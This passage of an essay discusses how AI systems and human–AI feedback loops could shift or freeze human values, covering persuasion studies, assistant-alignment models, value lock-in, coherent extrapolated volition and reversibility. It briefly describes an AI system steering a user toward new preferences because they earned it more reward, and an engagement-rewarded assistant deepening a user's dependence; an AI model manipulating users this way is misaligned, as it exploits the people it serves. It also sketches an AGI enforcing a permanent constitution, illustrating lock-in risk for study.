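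These conditions would rule out what happened to Bob, but the forgiving family's case might meet them all. Talk of control also raises Lewis's old worry about who does the controlling. A developer who takes responsibility for how people's values change needs some idea of which changes are good.

### When people and AI learn from each other

Persuasion becomes a feedback loop when the AI also learns from the people it persuades. Glickman and Sharot (2024) produced a small loop of this kind in experiments with 1,401 people, described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

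In one experiment, participants briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, choosing "sad" about 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw the AI's answers alongside their own, their rate of "sad" judgements rose from about 50 to 56 per cent. The bias did not grow in this way when people learned from other people.

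The increase occurred because the AI amplified a weak pattern in its training data and because people gave its answers more weight than another person's. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the AI had influenced them. Judging faces for half a second is very different from choosing how to live, but Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a social stereotype. After seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men, people became more likely to guess that a white man was a financial manager.

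Qiu and colleagues developed a theory of how such loops could affect a whole population. Suppose a hundred people are trying to estimate the temperature of a lake. Each takes her own readings and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person uses to update her estimate. But she mistakenly treats the report as fresh evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. She then tells her more confident belief to the AI, which counts the same readings again.

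Each time a piece of evidence goes round the loop, its weight multiplies by:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust is 0 if someone ignores another's belief and 1 if she considers it as reliable as her own. If the product is 0.5, a reading is counted once at full weight, then again at half weight, then at a quarter, and so on, for a total of twice its proper weight. That makes people overconfident, but new readings gradually correct their errors. If the product is above 1, each repetition adds more weight than the last. The earliest readings have been repeated most, so their errors overwhelm everything people learn afterwards.

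Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will then almost certainly never settle on the truth. They ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. The group moved towards the right answer when the product was 0.9, but at 1.1 every run ended in confident agreement on a wrong one. This threshold resembles the one in the model of a woman who chooses how much to value peace, where the outcome depended on whether b was above 1.

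With a hundred people, the product exceeds 1 as soon as both kinds of trust are above 0.1. That seems worryingly easy to reach, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting, whereas a developer who knew about it could give less weight to opinions that the AI had already influenced. New readings can reveal a lake's true temperature, but moral questions have no such agreed measurement, so a group that had settled on a bad value might have even less to correct it.

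Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process with language models in place of people. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions taken from an internet debating forum, on topics such as whether a falling population would be good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. The agents' opinions converged and their confidence rose. On one topic, the agents began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all held almost the same view. This shows that the mechanism can operate in ordinary language. But the researchers instructed the agents to trust the authority, and language models may agree much more readily than people do.

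Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly, and stayed lower, after the release of some new versions of the model. They suggest that each version had learned from what people wrote earlier and then reinforced it. In other cases, variety increased, perhaps because people found new uses for the chatbot.

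The WildChat result is weak evidence about values. A new version also attracts different users and encourages different tasks, and either could make messages less varied without anyone changing their mind. For example, if thousands of programmers began asking for help with their code, conversations would become more alike even if nobody's views on marriage or justice had changed.

### Assistants that remember an earlier self

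A personal assistant could produce a loop with only two members, the assistant and its user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind simulate a society in which everyone has such an assistant. They represent each person's values as a point in space, and each assistant keeps an estimate of where its user's point lies.

At every step, a person's values change a little at random, drift towards her neighbours' values, and shift as she learns from her circumstances. Her assistant also draws them towards its estimate of what she values, and moves that estimate part of the way towards her present values. Because the assistant learns from her past, its estimate is always somewhat out of date.

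The circumstances change too, sometimes gradually, as when a society ages, and sometimes suddenly, as when a new technology arrives. Tomašev and colleagues assume that some values suit the circumstances better than others. A simple case shows how an assistant can hold people back. Suppose everyone is alike, there are no random changes, and circumstances move steadily in one direction. In the long run, the distance between people's values and the ones that suit their circumstances is:

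distance = (s ÷ c) × (1 + a ÷ u)

Here s is how fast circumstances change, c is how fast people learn from them, a is how strongly the assistant pulls, and u is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. With invented values of s = 0.01 and c = 0.1, people without an assistant stay 0.1 behind. With an assistant whose pull is a = 0.2, they fall 0.14 behind if it updates quickly (u = 0.5). If it updates slowly (u = 0.02), they fall 1.1 behind, eleven times as far as without it.

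If the assistant never updated, people would change at only a third of the speed of their circumstances and keep falling further behind. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that fixed alignment risks value lock-in, and that more adaptive alignment could reduce this risk.

They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close, whether or not those values serve them well. A user and an assistant could therefore agree perfectly while both lost touch with the world. The user would see no reason to use the assistant less, because it would seem to understand them better than anyone.

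The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that people ought to adapt to their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim about this and accept that resisting society can sometimes be a moral duty. In a country sliding into tyranny, an assistant that reminded people of their former values might be the most useful thing they had. This pull toward former values could also substitute for the biological one that direct modification might weaken.

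The model also assumes that an assistant can only pull its user back towards her earlier preferences. Bob's system instead pushed him towards new preferences because they earned it more reward. A real product could easily do both. A company might train an assistant to reflect a woman's long-standing views on religion and politics, since she would stop using it if it argued with her, and also reward it for every extra hour she spent with it. After ten years, her views might have hardly changed, but she might want the assistant's company more than anyone else's.

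## Can harmful drift be prevented without freezing human values?

An AI assistant that keeps reminding a woman of her former values can protect her from manipulation, but it can also stop her from learning anything that would change her mind. Similarly, a safeguard strong enough to keep a whole society's values from becoming terrible would probably also preserve whatever is wrong with them now.

A small extension of the earlier model of drift illustrates the trade-off. The numbers are again invented, and the model assumes that some values really are better than others. Suppose a society starts one unit away from the best values it could have. In each generation, experience and argument close a share c of the remaining gap, while a safeguard pulls values back by a share a of their distance from the starting point. A random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 also pushes them one way or the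 other. If the society learns at all, the average error in the long run is:

average error = a ÷ (a + c)

| Pull of the safeguard (a) | Society that learns (c = 5%) | Society that does not learn (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average error 0, random spread 0.32 | Average error 1, random spread grows without limit |
| 5% | Average error 0.5, random spread 0.23 | Average error 1, random spread 0.32 |
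| 20% | Average error 0.8, random spread 0.15 | Average error 1, random spread 0.17 |

In the society that learns, the safeguard does more harm than good. The stronger version halves the random spread but leaves four-fifths of the original error in place permanently. In the society that doesn't learn, a safeguard doesn't correct the error, but it keeps values from eventually drifting arbitrarily far. Huemer thinks societies gradually discover moral truths, so he has reason to want weak safeguards. Hanson has more reason to want strong ones, because he thinks modern cultures have lost most of what used to correct them, but people can't easily tell which kind of society they live in.

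### How values could become permanent

For most of history, nobody could have frozen a society's values. Rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that technology could soon remove most of these obstacles. He expects uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

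MacAskill builds on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. It defines values as locked in when the range of values that powerful people or machines might ever hold has become much smaller, and values from outside that range are very unlikely to return. Society can still change in other ways. Riedel's earlier, narrower definition, described in *What is lock-in?*, required a single world power whose values never changed.

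MacAskill prefers the broader idea because it covers rulers who could change course but never will, which is motivational irreversibility at the level of a society.

He summarises how a dominant government could use AGI to make a constitution permanent:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it power over the machines that serve as police and soldiers.
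3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Regularly restart the original copy to check that later versions still have the same goal.

The last step would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.

Direct modification could have a similar effect with much less enforcement. A religious zealot might give himself a certainty that no evidence could shake. Ordinary people under social pressure might give themselves a permanent horror of the views their neighbours condemn. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to obey him. A dictator who could design his subjects would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support him.

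Well-meaning parents could also help freeze values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. If so, moral progress depends on new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. A society would have fewer such people if parents could choose their children's values, or if the old never died.

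Nobody would need all these powers at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use those years to secure itself for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before. If the government has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

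### Doubts that anyone could preserve their goals

Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is much less sure that lock-in will happen. He accepts that intelligent agents have a strong motive to protect their goals, and he sees why goal preservation might last once achieved. He compares it to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around for long enough may fall in and stay there, but it may also never fall in, or something may knock it out again.

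Tomasik doubts that a future civilisation will have one clear set of goals to protect. It may resemble an economy, whose overall direction emerges from the interactions of many agents pursuing their own ends. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so AI could speed up drift unless someone worked hard to prevent it. Even a single machine might fail to preserve its goals if it kept improving itself. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of altering its goals, they would be altered about a thousand times on average. Competing machines might accept that risk to improve faster.

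Tomasik also considers an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the influence of different values might settle in proportion to their holders' wealth. Children and employees often have values of their own, but machines could adopt their owners' values more faithfully. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital might then keep about 1 per cent of the influence. Tomasik replies that this could be true only on average, because some investments do far better than others, wars destroy some countries' wealth and spare others, and a coalition might set out to eliminate a particular set of values.

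MacAskill and Tomasik agree about why people would try to fix values in place but disagree about how likely the attempt is to succeed, and when. MacAskill thinks the decisive events could come within a few decades. Tomasik thinks that if values become fixed, they may first drift so far that they would seem almost completely alien to people today.

Storing the constitution partly addresses Tomasik's worry about accumulating errors, because an unaltered copy doesn't drift. It would help much less if later machines became too intelligent for the original to understand. Tomasik raises this problem for any mind that has to approve a more intelligent successor, and MacAskill's summary of the scheme does not solve it.

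Tomasik also argues, less convincingly, that it would be very surprising if, out of all the creatures that have lived over billions of years, people of this century were the ones whose values lasted. But no earlier creature could copy a mind or program a machine to enforce its laws, so whoever first has those tools will be in an unusual position.

Neither side has much direct evidence. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A permanent safeguard against drift will probably fail if Tomasik is right, but if MacAskill is right, it could succeed and preserve a mistake for millions of years.

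### Asking what people would want on reflection

One way to avoid freezing present values is to aim for the values people would reach if they thought harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as the first task for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were, and had matured together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

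In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend would see that Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man he hates but also hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky recognised that predictions of what people would want become less reliable the further they go from people's present wishes. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as she is now, "spread" for how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself. He thought all three should make the AI more cautious, especially about pushing people in a particular direction. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons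 nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

Yudkowsky also meant the proposal as a starting point from which people could choose something better. Under the proposal, the AI should replace itself or shut down if people's wiser selves would object to the whole arrangement.

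Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A later, more guarded account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the approach only to people extremely confident they can give an AI such a complicated goal. It also limits the AI to whatever most people would predictably want in common.

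Even perfect predictions by the AI could reproduce the drift they were meant to prevent. Steve wished he were less violent, and each time he got his wish, he wished to be less violent still. An AI that predicted who Steve wanted to become, and then who that man would want to become, could follow the same path to a Steve who favours human extinction. Yudkowsky's caution about distant wishes would stop it from acting on that wish. But he wanted distant selves to have a strong power to say no, so the peaceful Steve might still block police forces or contact sports. Yudkowsky also relies heavily on predicting regret, but people don't regret a change they no longer want to reverse.

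The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general objection in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. A woman might reflect alone or with friends, for a year or a million years, with or without changes to her brain. Nothing outside her own attitudes seems to make one of these procedures right, and if she asks an idealised self to choose, she has to decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people may have to choose what to value, because they can't discover it by following a procedure. Yudkowsky had conceded part of this by allowing that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones.

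Reflection can still help. If nearly every reasonable procedure for it gave the same answer, such as that nobody should be tortured for fun, people could be fairly confident in that answer. Reflection helps least where the procedures disagree, and they are likely to disagree about how forgiving or peaceful people should be.

### Waiting before irreversible choices

People could also do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before taking any step it could not undo.

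If the future is long, delaying a modification to study it loses little. Suppose a modification has a 10 per cent chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, and a century of study would reduce that to 5 per cent. If a good future would last a million years, the delay uses up 0.01 per cent of it. The study raises the chance of a good future from 90 to 95 per cent, so the expected length of that future grows by more than 5 per cent. People who live through the delay might object to it, since some of them would die without a treatment that could have helped them.

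A rule against irreversible steps would also have to cover changes that people could undo but probably wouldn't want to, such as those caused by a drug that wears off within a day but that nobody is willing to stop taking.

Enforcing the pause is harder. Any country that broke it might gain an advantage, and Hanson has objected that stopping them all would take something like a world government. That government would need surveillance and control of dangerous technology, and those powers could also give it the first ten secure years on the way to lock-in escape velocity. It might also do a poor job of reflecting on values, because a ruler without rivals need never hear an opposing argument, and MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate.

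The people doing the reflecting would change too. After three centuries, new generations would have taken over the discussion, and their values might have drifted for reasons unrelated to its arguments. Nobody could be sure whether they had reached agreement because they had found the best answer or because they had all grown up in the same culture.

### Letting values move within limits

A compromise would let values change within limits. Powerful AI systems would serve whatever people wanted at the time, except wants that someone had produced through lies, terror or addiction. If this left several options open, the systems would choose the one that best suited the instincts humans evolved with, such as delight in happy children and gardens. People could edit those instincts, but the systems would recognise the edited instincts only if the people who had them could survive with stone tools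 at least as well as an evolved species could. The systems would ignore new values that came from brain implants.

The survival test would help people to recover if civilisation collapsed. It would also exclude arbitrary desires, such as a craving to make as many paper clips as possible, while permitting some large improvements. For example, people in wartime often see the enemy as less than human, which makes killing easier. A genetic edit might allow this reaction only after clear evidence that the other side had dehumanised someone first. If everyone had the edit, nobody would be the first to dehumanise others. Edited groups could still fight back against unedited ones, so they might pass the test.

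Removing the genes that make some people callous would fail, because a few callous people could again do well among trusting neighbours. The AI systems would then have to keep considering what callous people would have wanted, even after they had all died. The forgiving family's descendants would probably fail as well, because they would be easy to exploit.

This test measures fitness rather than goodness. A more deceitful or warlike people might pass it easily, while a gentle people who relied on courts might not. It also sets few limits on how culture can change people's values.

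The compromise has another drawback. If later generations could repeal the limits, people whose values had already drifted might do so. Making the limits permanent would prevent this, but it would give the generation that wrote them a veto over everyone born afterwards. Lewis feared this kind of power, though limits leave later people more freedom than fixed values would.

### Protecting the freedom to choose differently

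Frischmann and Selinger would protect people's ability to choose their values instead of limiting which values they can come to hold. They describe humanity partly as a set of ideals that each generation inherits and has a duty to pass on, and they cite an 1838 speech by Abraham Lincoln about inherited law and liberty. They also argue that a society has reason to respect a majority's choices only if the people in that majority can choose freely, and that if they can, it is wrong for them to use that freedom to deny it to the next generation.

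The argument would rule out a drug that made children unable to question their upbringing, even if every parent wanted it. It has less force against the forgiving family, who lose only the inclination to refuse a dose, because Frischmann and Selinger's principle doesn't say how strong that inclination must be.

A society could build on their "freedom to be off" by requiring children to grow up without the drug and adults to spend several months off it before deciding whether to continue. Each generation would then judge the drug at least once while unaffected by it. This reverses Brennan's plan to give people some enhancements before birth. The requirement would not work for genetic changes, and it could be cruel to someone who needed the drug for severe depression. Children would also still learn from parents who took it.

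Pluralism needs protection because people can stop valuing it. To keep a society open to moral change, its members may have to make some rules permanent, such as those protecting free speech and the right to leave. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks such rules are acceptable, much as a tolerant country may refuse to tolerate those who would abolish tolerance. Each added rule makes it more likely that at least one is a mistake.

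### What the ability to go back is worth

A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on reversal. Suppose a modification has a 90 per cent chance of producing a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of producing a loss of 200, by the standards of the people deciding whether to begin. Let r be the share of bad results that people later undo, at no cost. Then:

expected value = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 × (1 − r) = 9 − 20 × (1 − r)

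| Situation | Share of bad results undone | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse it | 0% | −11 |
| People can reverse it, but it usually removes their wish to | 20% | −7 |
| Break-even | 55% | 0 |
| People can usually reverse it and want to | 80% | +5 |

The second and fourth rows could describe the same drug with the same antidote, which works 80 per cent of the time. If everyone with a bad result wants to go back, 80 per cent of the bad results are undone, and the drug is worth trying. If only a quarter of them want to, 20 per cent are undone, and it isn't. In that case, a perfect antidote would raise the expected value only from −7 to −6, while restoring everyone's wish to go back would raise it to +5, even with the original antidote. Preventing harm therefore depends on people wanting to reverse a change as well as being able to, and in this example wanting to matters far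 more.

People also have to notice that something has gone wrong. If they notice 80 per cent of bad results, want to reverse 80 per cent of those, and succeed in 80 per cent of their attempts, they undo only about 51 per cent, which would still leave the drug slightly below the break-even point.

Undoing too much is also harmful. If people undo 80 per cent of the bad results but mistakenly undo more than about 56 per cent of the good ones, the expected value falls below zero again. A society that undid every change its members' grandparents would have disliked could easily make that mistake.

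The figures are invented, and a smaller possible loss would make even an irreversible change worthwhile. The calculation also relies on the first generation's judgement of what counts as a loss. People who have changed may see the same result as a gain, which is why they don't reverse it.

### Keeping some people unchanged

If a modification can remove the wish to reverse it, a society needs people who still have that wish. The simplest arrangement is a staged trial in which a few hundred volunteers take a drug for a year and then stop. After it has worn off, researchers ask them whether they want to resume. The volunteers and an unmodified group agree beforehand on what would count as failure. This is a public version of Gandhi's promise to stop after five pills, except that people who haven't taken any are responsible for enforcing it.

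A trial has to be large to detect slow drift. By a common statistical rule, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires roughly this many people in each:

number in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, but a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 and one of 0.02 takes 40,000.

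A society might therefore keep a large unmodified population for as long as it used the technology. Unmodified people could remember what people used to care about and notice when their neighbours stopped caring about it. The Amish show that a community can decline many technologies for generations, although they rely on the surrounding country for defence. Unmodified people might need similar protection, along with guaranteed incomes if modified people outcompeted them for work. They would also be an imperfect comparison, because they would watch the same films as everyone else and might marry modified people.

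Some members of an unmodified group would want the modification for themselves or their children, and forcing them to stay unmodified for everyone else's benefit would be hard to defend. If they were free to leave, those who remained might be the people most hostile to change. They would then object to good modifications as well as bad ones, so their disapproval would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't settle whether a modification was harmful.

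Separate communities could go further by changing in different directions. One might make itself more forgiving, another more curious, and a third might refuse all modification. Suppose ten communities each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. This arrangement protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects the people in any one community.

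Real communities would not be independent. They would buy drugs from the same companies, copy whichever neighbour seemed happiest, and perhaps adopt the same AI systems. To keep their risks independent, they might have to limit trade and travel, which would also make it harder for unhappy people to leave.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill supports experiments with different kinds of society and suggests that where people choose to move is some evidence of where life is better. Directly modifying people's preferences weakens that evidence. If a community gives its members a drug that makes them love the place, few will leave, however bad it becomes. Movement into the community would be better evidence, because newcomers decide before they take the drug.

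The outcome also depends on the balance between attack and defence. If attack is easy, the most aggressive community may conquer the others and end the experiment. Bostrom's single world power could prevent this, but only by bringing back the danger of one permanent authority. If defence is very easy, each community could keep its territory and its values indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might happen once people settle other star systems, if those prove hard to conquer. The first division of the stars could then determine what share of the future goes to each set of values.

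A drug might one day turn a community into something its founders would have hated, while everyone in it was content. Neighbours could not easily justify an invasion, since the adults would be refusing help with clear minds. They could offer a home to anyone who wanted to leave, and ask to speak to the children before their first dose. They could also keep a record of what the founders had hoped for and show it to the next community considering the drug.
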